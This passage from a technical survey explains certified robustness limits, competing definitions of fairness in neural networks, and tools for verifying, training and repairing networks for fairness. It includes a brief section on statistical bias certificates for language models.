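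*LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing $L$ so that the softmax probabilities match how often the network is right. After each pass through the training data, the method finds the number $T$ by which the scores would have to be divided to achieve this, then divides $L$ by $T$. This lowers $L$ when the network is overconfident ($T>1$) and raises it when the network is underconfident ($T<1$). The process settles where $T=1$. This gives a reason for picking one point on the trade-off, but does not remove the trade-off.

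### Euclidean balls and boxes

Most local verifiers work with boxes instead of Euclidean balls. A similar certificate works for boxes when $m(x)>2L\varepsilon$, where $L$ is now the Lipschitz constant with distance measured by the largest change in any coordinate. Leino and colleagues found that multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives loose bounds in this case.

A Euclidean certificate covers a box if its radius reaches the corners. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so covering a box of 2/255 per value requires a radius of 111/255. LipNeXt's best certified accuracy at the slightly smaller radius of 108/255 is 55.8%, whereas methods trained for the box had reached 62.84% by 2023. The specialised methods are therefore still the better choice for boxes, unless certification has to be immediate.

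### Attention layers

Transformers, the design behind most language models and many vision models, use attention layers, which have no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. An attention layer computes weights by multiplying parts of its input together, then applies those weights to the input again. As the inputs grow, the output can change faster, with no upper limit on the rate.

Researchers have replaced the products with squared distances or with cosine similarities, which ignore the length of the vectors. The bound for squared distances gets worse as the input sequence gets longer. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) describes attention layers whose Lipschitz constant is 1 by design. Even so, as of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt borrows other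 features of transformers but leaves out attention.

### The ceiling from overlapping classes

Some of the missing certified accuracy may be impossible to achieve. If two inputs have different correct classes and lie within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, no classifier can be correct and robust at both, because their $\varepsilon$-balls overlap. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, use the overlap between classes to estimate the highest certified accuracy any classifier could reach.

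On an artificial dataset with a known distribution, two interlocking half-moons, the best possible ordinary accuracy is 91.46%. For changes of up to 0.15 per coordinate, the ceiling on certified accuracy is 85.72%, and a trained network reached 84.24%. For CIFAR-10, the estimated ceiling is 67.49% for changes of up to 2/255 per value. LipNeXt's 81.7% can exceed this ceiling because it concerns a Euclidean ball that does not contain the box of these per-value changes.

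The CIFAR-10 figure is much less certain than the half-moons figure. Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, so Zhang and Sun estimated it by spreading probability around each example image, and the result depends on how far they spread it. Critics of such ceilings object that the classes in real datasets are well separated. Zhang and Sun reply that human annotators disagreed about the labels of over a third of CIFAR-10 images. That disagreement limits accuracy on ambiguous images, but it does not show that clear pictures of cats and dogs lie within 4/255 of each other.

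Results under attack also suggest that the estimated ceiling is too low. Brau and colleagues cite a network that stays correct on 74% of CIFAR-10 images under attack, and the standard test for such figures allows pixel changes of up to 8/255, four times as large. Attacks can miss failures, so these results do not disprove the estimate.

Tolerating rare failures weakens the limit. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) proves that the corresponding error for probabilistic robustness is at least the worst-case error for a much smaller neighbourhood, where fewer inputs of different classes are close enough to conflict.

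## What fairness means as a property of a network

A Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes, is also one of the best-known definitions of fairness. It requires the network to treat similar people similarly, where the distance between two people measures how much they differ in the respects that matter for the decision. Other definitions require the output to stay the same when only a person's sex or race changes, or compare approval rates across groups. A network can satisfy one definition and violate another, so a proof of fairness is hard to interpret without knowing which definition the verifier checked.

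### Treating similar people similarly

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, define individual fairness for a procedure $M$ that gives each person a probability of every possible outcome. For all people $x$ and $y$,

$$D\big(M(x),M(y)\big)\le d(x,y),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two people for the task at hand and $D$ is the distance between their outcome probabilities. For a yes-or-no decision, $D$ can simply be the difference in the probability of "yes". If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of approval, the other's chance must be between 60% and 80%.

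The definition uses probabilities because a procedure without randomness would have to give the same answer to any two people less than 1 apart. A useful procedure usually cannot do this, for the same reason that no useful classifier is locally robust everywhere.

John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha (2020), in *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models*, define individual fairness with thresholds, which suit a verifier better. Two people count as similar if they differ by at most $\varepsilon_i$ in each feature $i$. The model's outputs for them may then differ by at most $\delta$ or, for a classifier, must be the same class.

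Individual fairness does not require good decisions. A lender that gives everyone the same chance of a loan satisfies it under any distance. Two advertisers can also satisfy it under the same distance while one targets people with good credit and the other targets people with poor credit.

### The flip test

A protected attribute is a feature, such as sex or race, that should not influence a decision. The flip test changes only this attribute and requires the decision to stay the same. With $s$ for the protected attribute and $x$ for all other features, the condition is

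$$\forall x,s,s':\quad N(x,s)=N(x,s').$$

*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) also measures how badly a program fails, using the share of possible inputs for which changing the attribute changes the output.

*Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) distinguishes fairness for one person from fairness over a whole domain, just as robustness can be local or global. Testing one person requires no verifier, because one can run the network once for each value of $s$. Over all possible people, the flip test is a 2-safety property, like global robustness, because it compares two runs of the network.

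Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*, also consider a relaxed form, in which the other features may differ slightly:

$$|x_i-x_i'|\le\varepsilon_i\ \text{for all } i\ \text{ and }\ s\ne s'\;\Rightarrow\;N(x,s)=N(x',s').$$

For example, the two people's ages might differ by up to five years. Every network that passes the relaxed test also passes the strict one.

Under the relaxed test, a 20-year-old man must get the same decision as an otherwise identical 25-year-old woman, who must get the same decision as a 30-year-old man, and so on. If every age is possible, a network can therefore pass only by ignoring age. Athavale and colleagues avoid this with the same confidence threshold they use for global robustness.

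The flip test has several names. Biswas and Rajan call it "individual fairness", and Boetius and Leue call it "dependency fairness". *NNV3* (2026), which describes a current verifier, and Google's machine learning glossary both call it "counterfactual fairness", a term that originally meant something else.

### What carries over from robustness

The thresholds that John and colleagues use cover robustness and both forms of the flip test:

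| Property | Permitted change to the protected attribute | Permitted change to other features |
|---|---|---|
| Global robustness | Small | Small |
| Flip test | Any | None |
| Relaxed flip test | Any | Small |

The formulas for robustness and fairness are similar, but their purposes differ. As *fAux* (2022) explains, robustness tests check for weaknesses to unusual or adversarial inputs, while fairness tests check the effect of protected attributes. A robustness certificate may be irrelevant to fairness. For example, if the data records sex as 0 or 1, a ball of radius 0.1 around a woman's record contains no men's records, so a certificate for that ball doesn't show whether changing the recorded sex would change the output.

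In *Individual Fairness Revisited*, Yeom and Fredrikson (2020) adapt randomised smoothing to output each class's share of the votes instead of only the winning class. Smoothing for robustness certifies a radius that varies between inputs, whereas individual fairness imposes the same condition on everyone. Yeom and Fredrikson prove that, with suitable Gaussian noise, the vote shares of any two-class network satisfy Dwork and colleagues' condition for a weighted Euclidean distance.

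The noise can be large. Suppose applicants whose incomes differ by 10,000 dollars should have approval probabilities at most 10 percentage points apart. The noise on income then needs a standard deviation of about 40,000 dollars. A feature with a weight of zero would need infinitely wide noise, which amounts to hiding it from the network.

Smoothing nevertheless reduced accuracy only slightly in their tests. On a task of detecting epileptic seizures from brain recordings, the original network was 96.6% accurate and a simple linear model 82.2%. With Gaussian noise, the smoothed network came within 0.2 percentage points of the original for two of the three kinds of distance tested. However, the guarantee covers only the vote shares. If a lender approves everyone whose share exceeds 50%, two nearly identical people on either side of that cutoff can still receive opposite decisions.

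### Counterfactual fairness

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a decision as fair to a person if it would have been the same had they belonged to a different group. Someone born a different race might also have had a different neighbourhood, school or income. The definition therefore needs a causal model, a set of equations that describe how the protected attribute and unobserved background factors produce the other features.

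With $\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a'}$ for the prediction after the protected attribute $A$ has become $a'$ and the other features have changed accordingly, the definition is

$$\Pr(\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a}=y\mid X=x,A=a)=\Pr(\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a'}=y\mid X=x,A=a)$$

for every prediction $y$ and every value $a'$. One first infers the background factors from the person's actual features, then changes the attribute, and finally recomputes the features and the prediction.

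If the observed features determine the background factors $u$ exactly, the condition takes a form that a verifier could check:

$$\forall u,s,s':\quad N\big(X(s,u),s\big)=N\big(X(s',u),s'\big),$$

where $X(s,u)$ gives the features that a person with background $u$ would have under attribute $s$.

Kusner and colleagues use the example of a car insurer to illustrate the difference from the flip test. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. People of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. Suppose a driver's preference for red is $x=u+2s$, where $u$ measures aggression and $s$ is 1 for that race and 0 for everyone else. The table shows two ways of setting the price for a driver with $u=3$ and $s=0$.

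| Price based on | Actual driver: $x=3$, $s=0$ | Flip test: $x=3$, $s=1$ | Counterfactual: $x=5$, $s=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| $x-2s$ | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Pricing by car colour alone passes the flip test but is counterfactually unfair. Pricing by $x-2s$ uses race and fails the flip test, but it is counterfactually fair because it recovers the driver's aggression. The two definitions agree if the protected attribute doesn't affect any other input, which is rarely true of sex or race.

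### Group fairness

Group fairness compares probabilities. Its simplest form, demographic parity, requires nearly equal rates of favourable decisions:

$$\big|\Pr(N=1\mid s=0)-\Pr(N=1\mid s=1)\big|\le\epsilon.$$

Equal opportunity makes the same comparison only among people who merit the favourable decision, such as applicants who would repay a loan.

These probabilities depend on who applies, so a certificate for one population may be false for another. A verifier therefore needs a distribution over people as well as the network. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) calls this distribution a population model and suggests fitting one to data.

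Galhotra and colleagues prove that in an artificial population where every combination of features is equally common, the gap in approval rates cannot exceed the share of inputs that fail the flip test. A network that passes the test therefore has equal approval rates in that population. In real populations, other features often correlate with the protected attribute, and the guarantee no longer holds.

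### Two lenders

Suppose men's and women's credit scores are both spread evenly from 0 to 100. A lender does not record sex, but it knows whether applicants shop at a certain store, where all the women and none of the men shop. It approves shoppers with scores above 80 and everyone else with scores above 20. This proxy lender approves 80% of men and 20% of women, yet it passes the flip test because sex is not an input. If every combination of score, store and sex were equally common, it would approve 50% of each group.

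Now suppose that men's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 but women's only from 0 to 80. A second lender approves men above 50 and women above 40, which is half of each group. It approves a woman who scores 45 but would reject her if her recorded sex were changed, so it fails the flip test. A single cutoff of 50 would pass the test but would approve 50% of men and 37.5% of women.

The table also applies the other definitions. The test for individual fairness is only whether people at distance zero receive the same decision. The test for counterfactual fairness assumes that sex determines where people shop and that being a woman lowers a person's score by a fifth.

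| Definition | Proxy lender | Two-threshold lender |
|---|---|---|
| Flip test | Passes | Fails |
| Demographic parity | Fails | Passes |
| Individual fairness, distance = difference in score | Fails | Fails |
| Individual fairness, distance = difference in rank among people of the same sex | Fails | Passes |
| Counterfactual fairness | Fails | Passes |

Group measures can also conflict. If each score is the exact percentage chance of repaying, the two-threshold lender approves 75% of the men who would repay and 75% of the women who would, so it satisfies equal opportunity. But 75% of approved men repay, compared with 60% of approved women. Kusner and colleagues cite proofs that when repayment rates differ between groups and predictions are imperfect, equal opportunity is incompatible with having equal repayment rates across groups among both the approved and the rejected.

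### Who chooses the distance?

Whether a network counts as fair can depend on the choice of distance, as it does for the two-threshold lender. Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator to impose the distance or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. They admit that justifying a distance is one of the hardest parts of their approach, but point out that credit scores and admissions formulas already compare people in this way.

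The distance also limits how much approval rates can differ between groups. Dwork and colleagues prove that if one can pair the members of two equally large groups so that the average distance within pairs is 0.1, any individually fair procedure has approval rates at most 10 percentage points apart. In the two-threshold lender's population, pairing men and women of equal rank gives an average of exactly 0.1 if the distance is the difference in score divided by 100. If the distance is instead the difference in rank, the average is zero and approval rates must be equal. Dwork and colleagues suggest a similar adjustment to the distance when a group's measured qualifications understate its potential because of unequal access to resources.

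Critics reply that any choice of distance is controversial and depends heavily on context. Yeom and Fredrikson therefore start from an existing model and compute the smallest distance under which it is fair, so that people can debate whether that distance is reasonable. For a linear model, this distance weights each feature by the size of its coefficient. If a model adds 2 points per unit of savings and 0.5 points for being a man, changing sex counts as much as a quarter of a unit of savings, and a regulator can object to that. Such distances are hard to compute for neural networks.

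*Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) discusses another proposal, which is to rely on a human arbiter. The arbiter might say which of two people a third resembles more. However, *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) notes that no method based only on samples can guarantee the condition for every pair of people.

### Does the flipped profile describe a possible person?

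Changing the sex in a medical record that mentions a pregnancy produces a record of a pregnant man. Similarly, the flip test compares each woman in the proxy lender's population with a man who shops at the women's store, although no man in that population does.

Galhotra and colleagues defend the test as an experiment on the software. They argue that if changing one input changes the output, that input has an effect. They also warn that testing only realistic inputs can hide discrimination. Users can still restrict the measurement to a particular population, since a bank, for example, may care only about its own customers. Biswas and Rajan let users narrow the domain with limits on the features, for example to salespeople with at least a high-school education who work more than 50 hours a week. A proof over all combinations of feature values also covers every real applicant, so impossible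 applicants are a problem only when the verifier reports one as a counterexample.

Kusner and colleagues object to such comparisons even when the profiles are realistic. A man and a woman with the same score may have reached it from different backgrounds, so comparing them doesn't show how the lender would have treated the same woman had she been a man. The usual reply is that nobody can observe how the lender would have treated her, and the answer depends on the assumed causal model. In the two-threshold example, suppose sex has no effect on scores and women's are lower for some other reason. A woman with a score of 45 would still have scored 45 as a man, and the lender would have rejected her as a man, so it would be counterfactually unfair.

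Kusner and colleagues accept that the assumptions are strong but argue that fairness cannot be judged without knowing how the features are related. Some causal models can be tested. If the observed features determine the background factors, and those factors are independent of the protected attribute, a decision based only on them must approve every group at the same rate. Unequal rates in the data would refute the causal model.

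### Which definition fits which decision?

The flip test works well for checking whether a system uses a protected attribute directly. Biswas and Rajan prefer it to group fairness because it protects every individual, whereas averages can hide offsetting discrimination. Boetius and Leue object that a developer can pass it trivially by withholding the attribute from the network. This is a practical problem because a network can still discriminate through proxies. Galhotra and colleagues recount that in 2016 Amazon's software excluded minority neighbourhoods from free same-day delivery without explicitly considering race. If a proxy is known, one can treat it as protected too, and the proxy lender then fails the test. This is harder when many harmless-looking features reveal the attribute only in combination.

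Demographic parity detects proxies even when no one has identified them. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge this advantage but object that parity does not constrain which members of each group get the favourable decision. A firm could interview equal shares of two groups but deliberately choose unqualified members of one, to justify rejecting that group later. Where parity is the goal, they propose enforcing it between groups while requiring that similar people within each group be treated similarly.

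Equal opportunity rules out some of these abuses by counting only qualified people, but it needs reliable records of who is qualified. Kusner and colleagues give the example of predicting crime from arrests. If police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, more of the people who break the law there have arrest records, and equalising error rates measured against those records preserves the bias.

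Counterfactual fairness can correct for such bias if the causal model is right, but someone still has to decide which effects of the protected attribute are unfair. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley admitted a smaller share of women than of men, largely because women tended to apply to more competitive courses. Kusner and colleagues consider the gap acceptable if applicants chose their courses freely and admissions within each course did not discriminate. Someone who thinks social pressure steered women towards those courses could reasonably disagree, and would then give the verifier a different property to check.

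## Verifying fairness

Verifiers for individual fairness try to prove that a network passes the flip test for every possible person, while verifiers for group fairness compare approval rates between groups in a stated population. Other methods train networks to be fair or repair unfair ones.

Most experiments use the same few public datasets. In Adult, the task is to predict from 13 attributes which of 32,561 people in the US census earn more than $50,000 a year. In German Credit, it is to predict from 20 attributes which of 1,000 borrowers are good or bad credit risks. In Bank, it is to predict from 16 attributes which of 45,000 clients of a Portuguese bank will take out a term deposit. The networks for these tasks are small, usually with no more than 300 neurons.

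### Fairify

Fairify, Biswas and Rajan's verifier, searches for two people who differ only in the protected attribute and receive different decisions. It describes two copies of the network to Z3, a general-purpose logic solver, and asks for a pair of inputs that makes one output positive and the other negative. When Z3 received this query for each of 25 whole networks, it settled only one of them within 30 hours. Fairify makes the problem smaller in five steps:

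1. Cut the range of each attribute into short intervals, which divides the input domain into boxes. In the main experiment, Bank had 510 boxes, German Credit 201 and Adult 16,000.
2. In each box, bound every neuron with interval arithmetic, and remove the neurons that are always inactive.
3. For each remaining neuron, ask Z3 whether it can be active at all, given the bounds on the previous layer. Remove it if not.
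4. Give Z3 two copies of the pruned network and 100 seconds to find an unfair pair or prove that the box contains none.
5. If time runs out, also remove some of the neurons that stayed inactive on 1,000 random inputs, and try again.

Steps 2 and 3 do not change what the network computes inside the box, so a proof for the pruned network there also holds for the original. Step 5 can change what the network computes, and in that case Biswas and Rajan suggest deploying the pruned version, although a system might then need different versions for different boxes.

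Splitting the input domain into boxes did not help Z3 unless the network was also pruned. On the Bank networks, the exact pruning steps removed between 76% and 96% of the neurons on average. In one box for an Adult network, these steps removed 86% of the neurons, and Z3 then took 21 seconds to find an unfair pair, two 89-year-olds who both worked 59 hours a week.

Fairify found unfair pairs for 19 of the 25 networks within 30 minutes each, and for three more within an hour using smaller boxes. The paper counts these networks as "verified" even though they failed the fairness test. Fairify did not prove any network fair over its whole domain.

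Fairify's results for single boxes can still show where a network is unfair. One German Credit network passed in 199 of 201 boxes, while another had unfair pairs in 195. On larger networks, Fairify settled too few boxes to show this. In half an hour on an Adult network with 200 neurons, it attempted only 8 of the 16,000 boxes and settled none.

Libra, an older verifier (Urban et al., 2020), looks for regions of the input space where the protected attribute can affect the decision. Unlike Fairify, it does not produce an unfair pair as evidence. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) notes that Libra was also slow, taking several hours on a network with 20 hidden neurons.

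### CertiFair and bounds on the score

*CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) uses self-composition, which joins two copies of a network into one, and passes the result to PeregriNN, a complete verifier built for ReLU networks, instead of a general-purpose solver. It sets a similarity threshold for each feature, so it covers both the strict and the relaxed flip test. When a network fails, CertiFair counts the combinations of categorical features, such as sex and occupation, for which the verifier finds no unfair pair.

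CertiFair also includes a training method, which computes an upper bound on how far the outputs of the two copies can differ and adds it to the training loss. Khedr and Shoukry prove that the network is fair if the bound reaches zero. However, the bound covers all pairs of people, including very different ones, so it can reach zero only if everyone gets the same output. A useful network therefore still has to go through the verifier after training. Khedr and Shoukry report that training improved fairness by 96% without a significant drop in accuracy.

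Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, bound the largest difference in treatment instead of checking for equal decisions. For a distance $d$ between people and a limit $\varepsilon$, they look for

$$\delta_{\max}=\max_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}|f(x)-f(x')|,$$

where $f$ is the network's output, such as the probability of approval. They write the problem as a mixed-integer program. For ReLU networks, the description of the network is exact. Smooth activation functions get upper and lower bounds made of straight segments, and more segments make the bounds tighter. The solver can stop at any time and still give a valid upper bound on $\delta_{\max}$. The method gave informative bounds for networks with up to thousands of neurons.

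The distance used to decide which people count as similar can be based on data. Benussi and colleagues give protected attributes a weight of zero, and can set the weights of other features according to how strongly they correlate with those attributes. This offers some protection against proxies, because people who differ mainly in a feature that correlates with sex can then count as similar.

A bound on the score holds regardless of the cutoff a lender later chooses. However, similar people on either side of the cutoff can still receive opposite decisions, as with smoothed vote shares.

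### FairQuant

Nearly every trained network treats someone unfairly, so the answer to whether a network is fair is usually "no". FairQuant measures how much of the input domain the network provably treats fairly. For each box of inputs, it uses bound propagation to compute one range of outputs for men and another for women. If both ranges are positive or both are negative, everyone in the box gets the same decision as their counterpart of the other sex; if one is positive and the other negative, everyone gets a different decision. Otherwise, FairQuant splits the box in two along the attribute that seems to influence the output most and repeats the analysis.

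Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that makes hiring decisions:

$$y=0.2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2a+0.5s+1.2b)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-0.2a+0.7s+0.4b).$$

Here $a$ is an interview score from 1 to 5, $b$ is years of experience from 0 to 5, and $s$ is 0 for women and 1 for men. An applicant is hired if $y>0$. There are 30 pairs of applicants who differ only in sex.

Over the whole domain, the computed range of $y$ is −0.2 to 2.64 for women and −0.8 to 2.37 for men, which isn't enough to certify any pair. For interview scores of 4 and 5, $y$ is at least 1.49 for women and 1.0 for men. The network hires all of these applicants, which certifies 12 of the 30 pairs, or 40%. Another cut certifies the six pairs with a score of 3, bringing the total to 60%.

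The other 12 pairs can be checked by hand. The network hires the woman and rejects the man in six of them, and treats both alike in the other six. The true share of fairly treated pairs is therefore 80%, so FairQuant's 60% at this stage is a valid lower bound.

The table compares FairQuant with Fairify on 32 networks, with a limit of 30 minutes each. COMPAS is the dataset on reoffending mentioned earlier.

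| Dataset and protected attribute | Networks | Hidden neurons | Certified by Fairify (%) | Certified by FairQuant (%) | FairQuant's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, age | 8 | 18–300 | 1–77 | 84–96 | 0.4–71 s |
| German Credit, age | 5 | 9–124 | 0–99 | 33–99.8 | 0.3–32 s |
| Adult, sex | 12 | 10–200 | 0–0.6 | 19–91 | 0.9 s–8 min |
| COMPAS, race | 7 | 24–10,000 | 0–80 | 97–98 | 0.01–101 s |

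FairQuant found unfair pairs for all 32 networks, including the three that Fairify had left unsettled. Its main advantage is that it cuts boxes only where necessary. Fairify uses boxes of a fixed size and cannot certify a box that contains even one unfair pair. On one German Credit network, 194 of Fairify's 201 boxes contained an unfair pair, and it certified 3% of the domain, while FairQuant certified 58%.

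The number of neurons is again a poor predictor of running time. The COMPAS network with 10,000 neurons took 101 seconds, while an Adult network with 200 neurons took eight minutes. COMPAS has only six attributes, and FairQuant divided its entire domain into fair and unfair parts.

On the other three datasets, everything that FairQuant did not certify remained undecided. After 15 cuts, it tests up to ten random people in the box and stops cutting that box if it finds an unfair pair. Otherwise it stops after 20 cuts, when a box covers about a millionth of the domain. The 81% of the domain that it left undecided for one Adult network may therefore contain many people whom the network treats fairly.

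Part of this gap comes from bounding the two groups separately. A network that ignores sex passes the flip test everywhere, but in any box that its decision boundary crosses, the output ranges for men and women both include zero, so FairQuant cannot certify the box. Tracking the difference between the two outputs, as verifiers of global robustness do, would certify these boxes immediately because the difference is always zero.

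### Shares of profiles and shares of people

FairQuant measures shares of the input domain by volume, so every combination of attribute values counts equally. The German Credit domain contains more than 435 trillion combinations, nearly all of which match no real person.

A certified share of the domain does not show how many real people are protected, because the two shares can be very different. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, tested networks both on the people in each dataset and on 100,000 random profiles. With age as the protected attribute, an Adult network was unfair to 21.6% of the people in the dataset but only 3.7% of the random profiles, while a Bank network was unfair to 1.1% of the people and 6.7% of the profiles.

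Verifying the network for one real person at a time avoids the problem. *NNV3* does this by computing all the outputs the network can produce when a person's attributes vary within a stated range. The table gives the percentage of people in the Adult dataset for whom it proved that the decision stays the same.

| Permitted change to other features | Network with 24 hidden neurons | Network with 50 hidden neurons |
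|---|---|---|
| None (flip test) | 89% in 0.78 s each | 87% in 0.72 s each |
| 0.01 | 87% in 0.89 s | 86% in 2.6 s |
| 0.05 | 69% in 2.2 s | 71% in 22 s |
| 0.10 | 22% in 5.5 s | 27% in 99 s |

Running the network once for each value of the protected attribute would give almost the same information as the first row. Verification becomes useful in the other rows, where it must cover infinitely many similar people. The percentages count only successful proofs, so the network may also treat some of the remaining people fairly.

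### Group fairness: integrating or sampling

Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues introduced FairSquare in 2017. It verifies group fairness for a population model, here a short program that generates random applicants. It compares groups by the ratio of their approval rates. For example, the fairness condition might be that the rate for women is at least 80% of the rate for men.

FairSquare bounds each approval rate by adding up the probabilities of boxes, as PV, the branch-and-bound method for probabilities, does. It finds these boxes with a solver. Suppose the bounds are 45% to 50% for women and 55% to 60% for men. The ratio then lies between 0.75 and 0.91, so the 80% requirement is undecided. If more boxes narrow the bounds to 48–49% and 56–57%, the ratio is at least 0.84 and the network passes.

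PV, which is newer, copes with large networks on problems of this kind but slows down as the number of attributes grows.

VeriFair, the tool from *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, draws random applicants from the population model and counts how many the network approves. It keeps sampling until the estimates are precise enough to decide whether the network is fair. Ordinary confidence intervals are not valid under repeated checking, so VeriFair uses wider ones that hold at all sample sizes at once. This lets it stop at any point without weakening the guarantee. It verified a recurrent network more than 100,000 times as large as the largest network earlier fairness verifiers had handled.

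If the sample size is fixed in advance, about 41,500 applicants from each group are enough, by Hoeffding's inequality, to estimate both approval rates to within one percentage point with 99.9% confidence. As with failure probabilities, the required sample size does not depend on the size of the network, so sampling is the more practical method for all but the smallest problems if a small chance of error is acceptable.

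### Training networks to be fair

Ruoss and colleagues proposed certified fair representations in 2020. An encoder turns each person's data into a short list of numbers, and training pushes the encodings of similar people close together. A classifier then uses only these encodings. If a ball around one person's encoding contains the encodings of everyone similar to them, and the classifier is locally robust in that ball, all of these people receive the same decision. Verifying fairness therefore becomes an ordinary local robustness problem. However, Benussi and colleagues point out that the method certifies a finite set of people one at a time, so the network may still be unfair to others.

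In 2025, Zhang and Sun tried to guarantee fairness for everyone by starting from a fair network and keeping it fair during training. They gave six networks small random weights and used Fairify to prove them fair over their whole domains in 2 to 38 minutes. Such networks are easy to verify but not very useful. The one for the Adult dataset was 75.4% accurate, about the same as predicting that nobody earns more than $50,000.

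During training, the method randomly replaces some people's protected attribute with another value, with a probability set so that the attribute's influence on each update cancels out on average. According to the main theorem, a network that is fair before an update is then "expected to be individually fair" after it.

This is weaker than the guarantee the paper claims for the finished network. Real updates use random samples, so the influence does not cancel exactly, and training makes many updates. Zhang and Sun bound the probability that an update strays far, but even a small remaining influence can produce an unfair pair near the decision boundary. They ran Fairify only on the untrained networks and tested the trained ones on held-out people.

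They also retrained networks with the earlier methods. The table gives averages over nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute.

| Training | Held-out people who pass the flip test (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.0 | 80.8 |
| Ruoss and colleagues | 94.5 | 79.9 |
| Benussi and colleagues | 94.2 | 75.3 |
| Zhang and Sun | 100 | 80.2 |

The average for Ruoss and colleagues' method does not reflect its very poor result on data about law students, where only 51% of people passed, compared with 99% or more in the other eight cases. Benussi and colleagues' method limits differences in the score rather than the decision, so the flip test does not measure exactly what the method optimises.

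Zhang and Sun's method lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on average and slowed training on Adult by only 2%. Accuracy fell more on COMPAS, from 72.5% to 67.8%. On German Credit, the trained networks were 75.0% and 75.5% accurate, while the untrained one was already 75.55% accurate. The trained networks may therefore have learned very little there, and a network that gives everyone the same answer passes the flip test automatically.

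The comparison omits the simplest way to pass the flip test, which is to withhold the protected attribute from the network. A more elaborate method should at least be more accurate than that baseline or satisfy a stricter definition of fairness.

### Provable repair

ProF, Ma and colleagues' method, changes a network that someone has already trained. It takes 100 people from the training data and makes the network provably fair to each of them and everyone similar:

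1. For each of the 100 people, bound the values that the last hidden layer can take across all similar people. Adjust the earlier layers by gradient descent to narrow these bounds, while also training on a few hundred ordinary examples to preserve accuracy.
2. Use a mixed-integer program to find the smallest change to the final layer that gives each person and everyone similar the same decision.

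The bounds need to be tight because loose ones force unnecessary changes. Ma and colleagues give the example

$$y=1-0.1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+6x_2)-0.1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-6x_2),$$

where the protected attribute $x_1$ can be anything from 0 to 8 and $x_2$ varies from −1 to 1. The network accepts the person at (4, 0), where $y=0.2$, but rejects a similar person at (8, 1), where $y=-0.6$.

Each ReLU can reach 14, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 28 on their sum. To keep $y$ from going negative, a repair based on this bound has to shrink both weights from 0.1 to 0.036. But the two ReLUs can't both reach 14 for the same person, and their sum never exceeds 16, so weights of 0.0625 would be small enough. ProF uses linear bounds, which limit the sum to 19.6 and allow weights of 0.051.

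In tests with one protected attribute, ProF took 18 seconds on average and reduced accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. The repaired networks never treated the 100 people, or those similar to them, unfairly. The proof covers only these people, but the repair also reduced unfairness across the full datasets, where the share of people treated unfairly fell from an average of 10.6% to 0.4%. Four tools that search for unfair pairs found between 84% and 95% fewer such pairs after repair.

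A much simpler repair is to continue training on copies of the data with the protected attribute flipped. This reduced the share of people treated unfairly only to 4.1%, but it took about one second and lowered accuracy by 1.8 percentage points.

### Bias certificates for language models

No verifier described here can analyse a large language model as a whole, and such a model's answers are not simply yes or no. In 2024, Chaudhary and colleagues proposed a statistical certificate that only requires running the model. The tester starts with a set of prompts that are identical except for the demographic group they mention, and adds the same random prefix to each. The prefix may be a string of random tokens or a variation on a known jailbreak (text designed to get around a model's safeguards). An automatic judge decides whether the answers show bias between the groups. Repeating this with many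 prefixes gives bounds, with a stated confidence, on the probability that the answers are unbiased.

For example, if 50 random prefixes produce no biased answers, the zero-failure bound gives 95% confidence that at least 94% of such prefixes produce none. The bound does not cover prompts on other subjects or prefixes from another source. An attacker can also search for one of the rare prefixes that do produce bias. Any mistakes the judge makes, such as overlooking a subtle stereotype, carry over to the certificate.

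### Certified networks that still discriminate

The proxy lender from the previous section approves far more men than women, but even the most powerful verifier would give it a perfect certificate under the flip test.

Certificates for equal decisions also depend on the cutoff. At a cutoff of zero, the hiring network treats all six pairs with an interview score of 3 fairly. If the firm raises the cutoff to 0.9 because it has fewer vacancies, it hires only the woman in four of these pairs. The firm would need to repeat the verification even though the network has not changed.

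A group fairness certificate can become false when the applicant population changes. The two-threshold lender, with cutoffs of 50 for men and 40 for women, approves both groups at the same rate only because women's scores stop at 80. If women's scores later spread evenly from 0 to 100, as men's do, the same rule approves 60% of women and 50% of men.
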